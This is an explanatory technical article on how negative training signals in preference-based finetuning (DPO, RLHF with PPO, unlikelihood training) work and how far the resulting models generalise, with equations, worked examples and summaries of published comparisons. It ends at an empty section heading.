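# Negative training signals on rejected outputs and how far preference-based finetuning generalises

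## How finetuning uses preferred and rejected outputs

Finetuning further trains a language model that has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers use it to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions. In supervised finetuning (SFT), they supply good answers and train the model to make those answers more likely. In preference-based finetuning, people or other models compare answers, and most methods then make the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. Hamdan and Yuret (2025) point out in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* that this is the stage at which training first includes answers marked as wrong or inferior.

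Developers care how a finetuned model behaves on inputs unlike its training data, because users will send such inputs. Preference-based methods may do better than SFT on these inputs. Any advantage could come from making the worse answers less likely, or from the several other differences between the two families of methods.

### Likelihood and the supervised loss

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The likelihood of a whole output y is the product of these probabilities:

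$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Products of many small probabilities are awkward to work with, so researchers take the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum measured in nats. This sum is the output's log-likelihood. An output of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a log-likelihood of about −69 nats. A large change in log-likelihood can reflect a small change per token. A fall of 15 nats makes an output 3.3 million times less likely, but if the fall is spread evenly over 100 tokens, each token's probability drops by only about 14 per cent.

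SFT minimises the negative log-likelihood of a target output, averaged over the training set:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi(y^+ \mid x)$$

Training computes the gradient of this loss, which is how the loss would change with each of the model's parameters, and takes a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. The formula contains no bad outputs. The probabilities at each position sum to one, so raising the target's probability lowers the total probability of the alternatives, but the loss does not determine which alternatives become less likely. Hamdan and Yuret found that, on multiple-choice questions, training on correct answers alone did little to reduce the likelihood of plausible wrong ones.

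### Preference pairs, reward models and RLHF

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two outputs, the preferred output y⁺ and the rejected output y⁻. Pairs are often easier to collect than good example answers, because a person who can't write a good summary may still be able to pick the better of two.

The older way to use them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the version that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and the team ran SFT on roughly 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt for another 33,000 prompts or so; nine ranked outputs yield 36 pairs. From these rankings the team trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a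 single number r(x, y). Its loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a judge prefers one item over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding a constant to every score therefore changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues had to fix the level by hand, and shifted the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero.

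In the last step the language model writes answers to about 31,000 prompts that carry no human labels, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model to score higher. Left alone, this process would find outputs that exploit the reward model's errors. The objective therefore includes a penalty for departing from a reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model:

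$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the log of the ratio of an output's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, averaged over outputs sampled from the trained model. A large β keeps the trained model close to the reference.

Best-of-N is a simpler way to use a reward model, in which N outputs are drawn and scored and only the best is kept. Using it to answer queries leaves the model's parameters unchanged but requires generating N outputs for each query. It can also be used in advance to produce targets for SFT, with the low-scoring outputs left out of the training data. Best-of-N training therefore uses human judgments of bad outputs, through the reward model, without training the model to make those outputs less likely, so it is a useful comparison for methods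 that do.

### The DPO loss and its gradient

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, does away with the separate reward model and with sampling during training. Their derivation starts from the RLHF objective above, whose exact solution has a known form: the best model multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(r/β), then divides by a constant Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, the same equation gives the reward in terms of the model:

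$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) would require a sum over all possible outputs and is far too expensive to compute. But the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) cancels. What remains of the reward, β times the log-ratio, is the implicit reward, written r̂ below. Putting it into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

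$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

A training step moves the parameters against the gradient of this loss, which is to say in the direction

$$w \,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\big], \qquad w = \beta \, \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^-) - \hat r(x,y^+)\big)$$

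The y⁺ term is an SFT step on the preferred output, and the y⁻ term is an SFT step on the rejected output with its sign reversed. Both are scaled by w. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes DPO as the sum of two losses, one that raises the probability of the preferred output and one that lowers the probability of the rejected output. This sum has the same gradient as the original loss if w is treated as a constant at each step. An experimenter can then weaken or remove one loss and leave the other in place.

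The weight is largest when the implicit rewards rank the pair incorrectly, and it shrinks towards zero as the margin in favour of the preferred output grows. With β = 0.1, one of the values that Rafailov and colleagues tried, w starts at 0.05, because training begins from the reference model, where both log-ratios are zero and σ(0) is one half. If the preferred output's log-probability later rises 5 nats above its reference value and the rejected output's falls 15 nats below, the implicit rewards are 0.5 and −1.5. The margin is then 2, and w is about 0.012, less than a quarter of its starting value.

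| State of training (β = 0.1) | Preferred output, change in nats | Rejected output, change in nats | Margin | Weight w | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.693 |
| Later | +5 | −15 | 2 | 0.012 | 0.127 |
| Later, both 20 nats lower | −15 | −35 | 2 | 0.012 | 0.127 |

With a smaller β, the weight falls more slowly. At β = 0.03, the same 20-nat difference leaves it at about 71 per cent of its starting value, so the model can drift much further from the reference before the updates become small.

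In the last row of the table, the preferred output is over three million times less likely under the model than under the reference, yet the loss is the same as in the row above. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so shifting both by the same amount leaves it unchanged. Lambert notes in *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course that a model can therefore lower its DPO loss while the preferred output becomes less likely, as long as the rejected output's likelihood falls faster. Researchers call this drop in the preferred output's likelihood "likelihood displacement".

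A separate reward model is also trained only on the difference between two outputs' scores, so the average score is arbitrary, which is harmless because only relative scores matter. In DPO, the score is based on the output's log-probability, so its level affects what the model writes. In theory, this level is fixed because the probabilities of all possible outputs for a prompt must sum to one. But a training pair contains only two of those outputs, so both can become less likely while outputs that no judge has compared become more likely.

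Finetuning can also lower an output's log-likelihood further than it can raise it. A log-likelihood cannot rise above zero, so a preferred output that starts at −40 nats can gain at most 40, but a rejected output's log-likelihood can fall without limit. Wang and colleagues note that the plain objective of lowering an output's log-likelihood is unbounded below and specifies no target to learn, which is part of why theorists understand it less well than SFT.

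### Where the negative gradient came from

Pushing down chosen outputs is older than preference training of language models. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, used it against repetition. When their model, trained only to maximise likelihood, continued a text by always picking the most probable next token, 43 per cent of the short token sequences in its continuations were repeats, against 0.5 per cent in human text. They blamed the training objective and added a term to it. At each position t, besides raising the true next token, they lowered a set C of unwanted tokens:

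$$L = -\log \pi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C} \log\big(1 - \pi(c \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

In the basic version, C held the tokens that had already appeared in the text, so the method required no human judgments. In a second version, the model wrote whole continuations during training, and the loss lowered the probability of tokens in them that belonged to a repeated sequence. Welleck and colleagues traced the general idea to earlier structured prediction methods, such as the structured perceptron of 2002, which raise a model's score for true examples and lower it for false ones, often generated by the model itself. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) combined unlikelihood training with reinforcement learning.

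The unlikelihood term and the lowering part of DPO weaken in different ways. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. The unlikelihood term pushes down an unwanted token's logit with a force proportional to the token's probability p, so the push has almost vanished at p = 0.01. Minimising log p directly, as the lowering part of DPO does, pushes with force 1 − p, which is nearly full strength at p = 0.01. In DPO, only the weight w limits this push, and w depends on the margin between the two outputs, not on how improbable the rejected one has become. Rafailov and colleagues report that training without the weight can cause the model to degenerate.

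### Why reinforcement learning has one too

The RLHF objective contains no term for rejected outputs, but the algorithms that optimise it routinely make some outputs less likely. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They use the term "negative gradient" for any part of an update that multiplies the gradient of an output's likelihood by a negative coefficient.

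The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, samples outputs from the current model and changes the log-likelihood of each in proportion to its reward. Raw rewards make the updates noisy, so practitioners first subtract an average. Suppose a model writes four answers to one prompt and the reward model scores them 2, 3, 4 and 7. The average is 4, so the coefficients are −2, −1, 0 and +3. The update lowers the likelihood of the first two answers even though their rewards were positive. PPO uses a refined version of this coefficient, called the advantage, for each token, and limits how far repeated updates on one batch of samples can change a token's probability. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is commonly used to train reasoning models, compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt, much as in the example. Wang and colleagues split the losses of both methods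 by the sign of the advantage, and the negative half has the same role as the y⁻ term in DPO.

The parallel between REINFORCE and DPO is imperfect. In REINFORCE, the gradient of the log-likelihood averages to zero over fresh samples from the current model, so subtracting a constant from every reward changes the noise in the update but not its expected value. With unlimited samples, one could add 10 to every reward in the example, making all the coefficients positive, and the model would learn the same thing. The negative gradient in REINFORCE therefore depends partly on which reward is set as zero. DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, where this identity does not hold, and removing the term that lowers the likelihood of rejected outputs changes the training objective.

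### Sorting the methods

Tajwar and colleagues classify finetuning methods by whether they have a negative gradient and whether they sample on-policy, which means training the model on outputs it currently generates. Off-policy data come from another model, people, or an earlier version of the same model. The table uses their classification and adds GRPO.

| Method | On-policy sampling | Negative gradient |
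|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations or on preferred outputs | No | No |
| SFT on best-of-N outputs drawn once, in advance | No | No |
| SFT on best-of-N outputs redrawn during training | Yes | No |
| DPO and its close variants | No | Yes |
| REINFORCE, PPO, GRPO | Yes | Yes |

PPO differs from SFT in both columns. It also uses a reward model and, as Rafailov and colleagues observe, extra unlabelled prompts, so if PPO wins a comparison with SFT, the negative gradient is one of several possible explanations. Comparing DPO with SFT on the preferred outputs of the same pairs comes closer to isolating the effect of the negative gradient, because both methods train on the same prompts and neither draws new samples. However, DPO not only adds a lowering term but also scales its raising term by w, which depends on the reference model. The cleanest test uses one algorithm and changes only the strength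 of its negative part.

### Two ways to go beyond the training data

Researchers in this field use "generalisation" and "out-of-distribution" in two senses. One concerns whether behaviour learned on one kind of prompt carries over to another, for example when a model finetuned to summarise forum posts receives a news article. Researchers usually measure this with the generalisation gap, which is the score on prompts like the training prompts minus the score on prompts unlike them.

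The other concerns outputs. The prompts stay the same, but the reference model gives little probability to the answers with the highest rewards. Tajwar and colleagues study what happens in this case and which methods can move probability to those answers.

Suppose judges prefer two-sentence summaries and the reference model nearly always writes five sentences. If the finetuned model writes two-sentence summaries of the forum posts it trained on, it has learned to produce outputs that the reference model rarely produced. If it also does so for legal contracts, it has generalised to new prompts. A model could learn to write two sentences about forum posts but still write five about contracts. Had the reference model already written short summaries half the time, a slight adjustment would have been enough, and that adjustment might carry over to contracts without the model learning to write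 anything it seldom wrote before.

Evidence about whether a method can reach rare outputs is weak evidence about how it generalises to new prompts, and vice versa, because the two depend on different things. Reaching rare outputs depends on how far and how fast the updates move probability on prompts in the data, and the loss acts on those prompts directly. Neither the SFT loss nor the DPO loss has a term for prompts outside the data. Outputs on those prompts change only because the model uses the same parameters for old and new prompts, so a method that moves probability quickly on its training prompts might still generalise the wrong behaviour to new ones.

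The two can also vary together, since the good answer to an unfamiliar kind of prompt may well be one that the reference model seldom gives. To separate their effects, an experimenter has to hold one constant. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, did this for reward models. For what they call prompt shift, they trained on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and tested on preferences between summaries of news articles, with the same labellers judging both. For response shift, they kept the prompts of one dataset and replaced the answers with ones from a different language model. They measured how often a reward model, implicit or separately trained, ranked a pair of answers as the judges had. This tests only scoring, and a model that ranks two given answers correctly may still not write the better one itself.

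## How supervised and preference-based finetuning compare on new inputs

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compares the outputs of supervised and preference-trained models on new kinds of input. It tests three systems built from Meta's LLaMA 7B: an SFT model, an RLHF model trained with PPO, and best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model.

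The team studied two tasks, summarisation and instruction following. For summarisation, they used about 120,000 Reddit posts with their summaries for SFT and trained the reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries of such posts. The new inputs were news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For instruction following, they took already trained models from AlpacaFarm, a public framework for studying methods that learn from feedback. They tested these models on unseen instructions similar to the training data and on two sets of different instructions. AlpacaEval gathers instructions from several public datasets. Sequential Instructions, which the team generated with an OpenAI model, asks for several connected steps in each prompt, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today.

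GPT-4 compared each output with a reference answer, and a system's win rate is the share of these comparisons it won.

| Training task | New inputs | Ranking on new inputs, best first | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | News articles | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | Similar for all three |
| Following instructions | AlpacaEval | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Similar for all three |
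| Following instructions | Sequential Instructions | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Much smaller for RLHF |

RLHF beat SFT on familiar inputs and on every set of new ones, but its generalisation gap was clearly smaller only on Sequential Instructions. Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF's advantage grows as inputs differ more from the training data, which would help explain why RLHF models do well with real users.

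Sequential Instructions may not be a large shift in subject matter, though. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, used numerical representations of meaning to measure how similar the prompts in each test set are to the AlpacaFarm training prompts. Sequential Instructions scored 0.150, AlpacaEval 0.079, and the in-distribution test set, which has new instructions of the same kind as the training data, 0.134. By this measure, Sequential Instructions is closer to the training data than the in-distribution set is. Its prompts are harder, but their subjects are familiar. Output length may also account for some of RLHF's advantage here, because Kirk and colleagues observe that RLHF models tend to write longer outputs, which have more room to complete every step of a multi-step request.

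The size of a gap can also depend on the judge. On a large set of existing human comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with the human choice 71.7 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 65.5 per cent for news articles, about as often as human labellers agree with each other. In a smaller check, Kirk and colleagues had people and GPT-4 judge SFT and RLHF summaries of 25 inputs from each test set. When GPT-4 judged, RLHF's win rate fell from 40 per cent on Reddit posts to 24 per cent on news articles, while SFT's fell twice as far, from 40 to 8. When people judged, RLHF's fell from 48 to 30 per cent and SFT's from 40 to 30, so SFT had the smaller gap. Samples of 25 are far too small to settle which method loses less, but the choice of judge can evidently change which gap is smaller, even when the judges agree on roughly 70 per cent of individual comparisons.

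### How much the reward model explains

Best-of-16 leaves the SFT model's parameters unchanged, so a negative gradient on those parameters cannot explain its results. On summarisation, it beat RLHF on both Reddit posts and news articles. For instruction following, GPT-4 also compared the systems' answers directly, and the win rates of RLHF and best-of-16 against SFT each rose by about 3.5 per cent from the familiar instructions to AlpacaEval. On these two shifts, best-of-16 kept its advantage over SFT about as well as RLHF did.

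Kirk and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with OPT, a family of older models, in five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They split the Reddit data by post length, sentiment or forum, trained on one part and tested on the other. At the largest size, best-of-N with 64 draws beat RLHF, and RLHF beat SFT. This evidence is weaker because another reward model, trained on the full set of human comparisons, scored the outputs. That gives an advantage to RLHF and best-of-N, which both optimise for a reward model trained on part of the same set.

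Sequential Instructions is the exception, since RLHF scored higher there than best-of-16 and lost much less. The team did not investigate why the ranking changed between tasks, and they note that the training procedures differed. One possible reason is that best-of-16 can choose only among answers the SFT model writes. An answer with a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in a single draw has at most a one in 625 chance of appearing among 16. PPO is not limited in this way, because it can keep raising an answer's probability over many updates. If the SFT model seldom completes every step of a multi-step request, best-of-16 would usually find no complete answer, but PPO could make complete answers common.

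Best-of-16 is also an imperfect control for RLHF because it applies the reward model to the new inputs themselves, whereas an RLHF model answers them using only what it learned from the training prompts. Best-of-16 therefore works on news articles only if the reward model does, and in this case it did. The reward model's accuracy fell from 75.8 per cent on Reddit posts to 71.6 per cent on news articles, but agreement between human labellers falls by about as much, from roughly 70 to 66 per cent. Kirk and colleagues also found the same generalisation gap for best-of-16 as for SFT. If the reward model had become less reliable on news, the gap for best-of-16 would have been wider.

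A closer control would be to train a model with SFT on best-of-16 outputs for the training prompts, then test it on new inputs without the reward model. Kirk and colleagues did not train such a model, so their results show only that a reward model can account for much of RLHF's gain on two shifts. They do not establish what accounts for the gain on Sequential Instructions.

### The loss of output diversity

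RLHF's higher scores came with less varied outputs. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs and measured how much each set of 16 varied in wording, meaning and logic. The LLaMA model's summaries varied much less in wording and meaning after RLHF than after SFT, with no clear difference in logic. For the largest OPT model, diversity of meaning was 0.06 after RLHF and 0.45 after SFT. This score is one minus the average similarity between outputs, so the 16 RLHF summaries of a post had an average similarity of 0.94.

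When the team instead compared summaries of different posts, the largest OPT model scored 0.73 after both SFT and RLHF, so it still adapted its summaries to the posts. The smallest OPT model, with 125 million parameters, scored 0.73 after SFT but 0.63 after RLHF, so its summaries of different posts had also become more alike. The LLaMA model's score fell slightly after RLHF, but not with best-of-16. Researchers call this drift towards one style or kind of answer "mode collapse".

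Optimising the RLHF objective itself reduces diversity, so a fall in diversity is not necessarily a sign of the negative gradient. Kirk and colleagues used a β of 0.05. If two summaries of a post differ in reward by 1, the objective's exact solution multiplies the odds of the higher-reward one over the other by exp(1/0.05), or about 485 million. A model close to this solution would write almost the same summary every time. By this explanation, a larger β should preserve more diversity, but when the team raised β, performance and the diversity of outputs for a single input both fell. According to *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, the supervised and reward-based stages also have different effects on the diversity of a model's token predictions and on that of its whole outputs, so one can't be inferred from the other.

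The trade-off between performance and diversity also depends on the task. In initial tests on instruction following, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspect that their measures, which suit short outputs, work poorly on longer answers. Janiak and colleagues also found only small differences on instruction following when they averaged three measures, although diversity of meaning fell under most of the preference-based methods they tried.

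### Harmful requests from unfamiliar datasets

Janiak and colleagues extended the comparison to six methods. They started from the AlpacaFarm SFT model, again a LLaMA 7B, and compared it with best-of-16, PPO, DPO and two relatives of DPO. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses single outputs marked desirable or undesirable, so it does not need pairs. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) uses no reference model and adds a term to the SFT loss that widens the difference between preferred and rejected outputs. PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO can all lower the likelihood of disfavoured outputs.

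The team trained these four methods on instruction-following data and about 10,800 safety examples, each with one safe and one unsafe answer to a prompt. They then measured how often each system gave a harmful answer to requests from the same safety dataset and from two others, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor. A larger model, LLaMA 3.1 70B, judged the answers and agreed with human annotators on 98.4 per cent of these safety verdicts. The figures below are the percentages of harmful requests that each system answered instead of refusing. The last column gives results for a second base model, Qwen2, on which the team did not test best-of-16 or PPO.

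| Method | Same safety dataset | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor | DataAdvisor, Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5 | 58.1 | 91.3 | 83.4 |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0 | 45.3 | 73.9 | – |
| ORPO | 8.5 | 41.6 | 45.8 | 59.8 |
| KTO | 4.0 | 28.6 | 34.3 | 15.8 |
| PPO | 5.2 | 17.9 | 2.0 | – |
| DPO | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 42.1 |

DPO and PPO kept almost all of their safe behaviour on DataAdvisor, where the SFT model answered nine in ten harmful requests. DPO refused at most about 2 per cent of harmless requests, so its score did not come from refusing everything.

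The SFT model had never seen the safety data, so the size of the difference from SFT is little evidence of how the two kinds of loss compare. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that this design is somewhat unusual and explain that it isolates the effect of adding safety preferences. To compare the losses, they would have needed an SFT model trained on the same 10,800 safe answers, and that model might also have learned to refuse.

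Comparing best-of-16 with PPO is more informative, because both used the same reward model, which was trained on the safety data. On DataAdvisor, best-of-16 answered 73.9 per cent of harmful requests and PPO only 2.0 per cent. In the summarisation result, by contrast, best-of-16 beat RLHF using the reward model alone. Best-of-16 probably did worse on DataAdvisor because the SFT model rarely refuses, so there are few refusals among the 16 samples to select. Best-of-16 reduced harmful answers on DataAdvisor by 17 percentage points at a temperature of 1.0 but by only 3 at 0.1, where the model nearly always picks the most likely token and the 16 samples are almost identical.

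A shortage of refusals may not fully explain why best-of-16 sampling gave so few safe answers. At a temperature of 1.0, the SFT model avoided a harmful answer on about 9 per cent of DataAdvisor requests. If every draw on every request had that chance, 16 draws would include a safe answer for about 77 per cent of requests, yet best-of-16 gave one for only 26 per cent. Either the SFT model almost never refuses most of these requests, or the reward model often scores a harmful answer above a refusal. In both cases, choosing among 16 samples was not enough, and the model had to be trained to refuse. That training may not have needed a negative gradient, since SFT on refusals also raises their probability.

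The methods with a negative gradient differed greatly from one another. On DataAdvisor, the model answered 45.8 per cent of harmful requests after training with ORPO and 2.4 per cent after training with DPO. Janiak and colleagues suspect that the SFT term in ORPO's loss weakens its generalisation, but ORPO's learning rate was also eight times DPO's, and other settings differed. With Qwen2, KTO did far better than DPO. Safe behaviour can therefore transfer well or poorly under methods with a negative gradient, and the ranking of the methods differs between base models.

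### Answer quality at different temperatures

The differences between SFT and DPO were much smaller on harmless prompts. Janiak and colleagues scored instruction-following answers as factual if they were at least as accurate and complete as a reference answer. For Reddit summaries, which were new inputs for these models, they used a classifier that detects claims the source does not support.

| Test set | SFT, temperature 0.1 | DPO, temperature 0.1 | SFT, temperature 1.0 | DPO, temperature 1.0 |
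|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar instructions | 76.1 | 77.9 | 74.0 | 76.5 |
| AlpacaEval | 62.0 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 66.2 |
| Sequential Instructions | 75.8 | 82.7 | 75.8 | 85.0 |
| Reddit summaries | 83.0 | 82.8 | 75.8 | 81.2 |

At a temperature of 1.0, DPO leads SFT by 5 to 9 points on all three sets of new inputs. At 0.1, the lead is 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and disappears on Reddit summaries. Most of the change on Reddit summaries comes from the SFT model, which loses 7 points as sampling becomes more random. A model that gives less probability to poor tokens loses less from random sampling, so some of DPO's apparent advantage in generalisation may come from a more concentrated output distribution. A developer can also concentrate an SFT model's output distribution by lowering the temperature.

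DPO leads on Sequential Instructions at both temperatures, and this is the test set where RLHF had its clearest advantage in the earlier study. Length may again contribute to the lead, because the definition of factuality includes completeness and DPO's answers were long. At the lower temperature, the judge rated DPO at least as concise as the reference on 31 per cent of Sequential Instructions, against 57 per cent for SFT. These figures are rough, because human annotators agreed with only 63 per cent of the judge's conciseness verdicts.

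### When there are only two possible outputs

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, gave SFT and DPO the same information. They trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The correct label was both the SFT target and DPO's preferred output, and the incorrect label was DPO's rejected output. SFT alone reached 89.87 per cent accuracy, DPO alone 89.46, and SFT followed by DPO 90.05. They ran each setting once and treat the differences as descriptive.

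Such close results are what the arithmetic predicts. With two possible labels, the probabilities of the correct and incorrect label sum to one, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. Let m be the log of the ratio between them:

$$m = \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi(y^- \mid x)}$$

The SFT loss is then −log σ(m). The DPO loss, which Feng and Yang write without a reference model, is −log σ(βm). Minimising either loss increases m, and their gradients differ only in how quickly they shrink as m grows. DPO's negative gradient adds no new direction to the update, because SFT already lowers the probability of the only alternative.

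Open-ended writing allows a vast number of alternatives to each training response, and SFT does not determine which of them become less likely. If the negative gradient has its own effect on generalisation, that effect should appear in such tasks. The accuracies above also come from question pairs like those in training, so they are evidence of how well the two methods learn a task, not how they handle new inputs.

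### How well DPO ranks unfamiliar outputs

Lin and colleagues compared DPO's implicit reward with a separately trained, or explicit, reward model. Besides testing prompt shift and response shift, they trained on one preference dataset and tested on five others, which mix both kinds of shift. They did this with three training datasets and three base models of two to seven billion parameters.

On data similar to the training data, the explicit reward model and the implicit reward were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52 per cent of experiments. On shifted data, the explicit model was more accurate over 90 per cent of the time. Across five shifted settings, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 per cent lower on average and 7 per cent lower at most.

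DPO's implicit reward and the explicit reward model both learn from rejected outputs, but only DPO does so by lowering the probability that the model writes them. The implicit reward ranked unfamiliar outputs slightly less accurately, which suggests that lowering this probability isn't an especially good way to learn what judges dislike. However, the two were trained at different learning rates, and DPO made two passes over the data while the explicit reward model made one. A small loss in ranking accuracy also may not lead to worse writing. In the LLaMA results on harmful requests, DPO did about as well on unfamiliar datasets as PPO, which used an explicit reward model.

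### What changes together with the loss

None of these comparisons changes only the negative gradient in a setting where it could affect the result. The table lists the other differences between the two sides of each comparison.

| Comparison | Training data | Reward model | Trains on fresh samples | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and RLHF (Kirk and colleagues) | RLHF adds preferences | RLHF only | RLHF only | RLHF only |
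| SFT and best-of-16 (Kirk and colleagues) | Best-of-16 adds preferences | Best-of-16 only | Neither | Neither |
| SFT and DPO (Janiak and colleagues) | DPO adds preferences and safety data | Neither | Neither | DPO only |
| PPO and DPO (Janiak and colleagues) | Same | PPO only | PPO only | Both |
| SFT and DPO (Feng and Yang) | Same | Neither | Neither | DPO only, but redundant |

The training data can favour preference-based methods even when the prompts are the same. In the summarisation experiments, SFT imitated the summaries that came with the Reddit posts, whatever their quality. The reward model was trained on the choices of contractors who compared summaries using a list of quality criteria. GPT-4 later judged the outputs by separate criteria, which called for precise and concise summaries of the most important points. RLHF was therefore trained towards something closer to the test's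 standard. For instruction following, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote both the SFT targets and the reference answers. An SFT model that imitated it perfectly would win only about half of its comparisons, while RLHF could in principle win more. The AlpacaFarm preferences also compared the SFT model's own outputs, so they contained information about that model's mistakes that the SFT targets lacked.

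Reward quality alone can change the result. Lin and colleagues showed this with iterative DPO, in which a model writes new answers, a reward model ranks them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. They compared an explicit reward model with DPO's implicit reward, using the same new prompts and the same loss, so both versions had a negative gradient. After the initial DPO training, the model had a length-corrected win rate of 10.1 per cent against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. Two further rounds raised this to 13.9 per cent with the explicit reward model and 11.1 per cent with the implicit reward.

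## Where the probability goes when an output is pushed down

When training lowers the probability of a rejected output, other outputs gain probability. Which ones gain depends on the softmax function, which turns a model's logits into probabilities, and on how much probability each output already has.

### One update on four outputs

Softmax exponentiates each logit z and divides by the total:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

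Suppose a prompt has only four possible outputs, A, B, C and D, and each has its own logit, which training can change without affecting the others. The derivative of log p_l is 1 − p_l with respect to output l's own logit and −p_j with respect to the logit of any other output j. A step of size η that lowers output l therefore changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_l = -\eta\,(1 - p_l), \qquad \Delta z_j = +\eta\, p_j \quad (j \neq l)$$

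Every other logit rises in proportion to that output's own probability, so the likeliest alternative gets the largest boost.

The table shows how different updates change the probabilities of the four outputs, which start at 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. The updates use η = 1, a large step that makes the changes easy to see.

| Update | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
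| Lower D | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Lower A | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Raise B (SFT) | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Raise B, lower D | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Raise B, lower A | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Lowering D makes B and C less likely too, although the update penalised only D. Their logits rise by 0.25 and 0.10, but A's rises by 0.60, and the total in the softmax formula grows by a factor of 1.54. An output gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the logarithm of that factor, about 0.43, so only A becomes more likely. A gains about 11 percentage points, of which less than 4 come from D and the rest from B and C. A second identical step takes D from 0.013 to 0.003 and A from 0.71 to 0.81. By then D has very little probability left to lose, but the push on its logit is close to full strength, and nearly all of A's gain comes from B and C.

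Lowering A has a different effect. A had most of the probability, and all three alternatives gain from its fall. For small steps, one inequality covers both cases. Lowering output l raises output j when

$$p_j + p_l > \sum_k p_k^2$$

The sum on the right measures how concentrated the distribution is. It equals 1 when one output has all the probability and 1/n when n outputs share it equally. In this example it is 0.435. B and D together have a probability of 0.30, which is less than the sum, so pushing D down also lowers B. Pushing A down raises B, because A and B together have 0.85, which is more than the sum.

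SFT on B raises B's logit by 0.75 and lowers the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, by 0.60 for A, 0.10 for C and 0.05 for D. Most of the probability B gains comes from A, and D's probability barely changes.

Combining the two updates gives a preference pair in which B is preferred and D rejected. DPO weights the two updates equally, so a single DPO step has this form. Raising B lowers A's logit by 0.60, and lowering D raises it by 0.60, so the two changes cancel. The same happens for C. Overall, B's logit rises by 1, D's falls by 1, and the rest don't change. A therefore stays six times as likely as C. Raising B alone, as SFT does, would have cut that ratio to about 3.6, and lowering D alone would have raised it to about 9.9.

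Training on the pair leaves B at 0.49, below the 0.53 that SFT reaches, because lowering D cancels SFT's downward push on A. But it widens the margin between B and D more than SFT does. B starts 5 times as likely as D and ends 37 times as likely, compared with 11 times after SFT. If the judges had rejected A instead, B would have reached 0.65. Whether a negative gradient helps or hinders the preferred output can therefore depend on which output it lowers.

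### The squeezing effect

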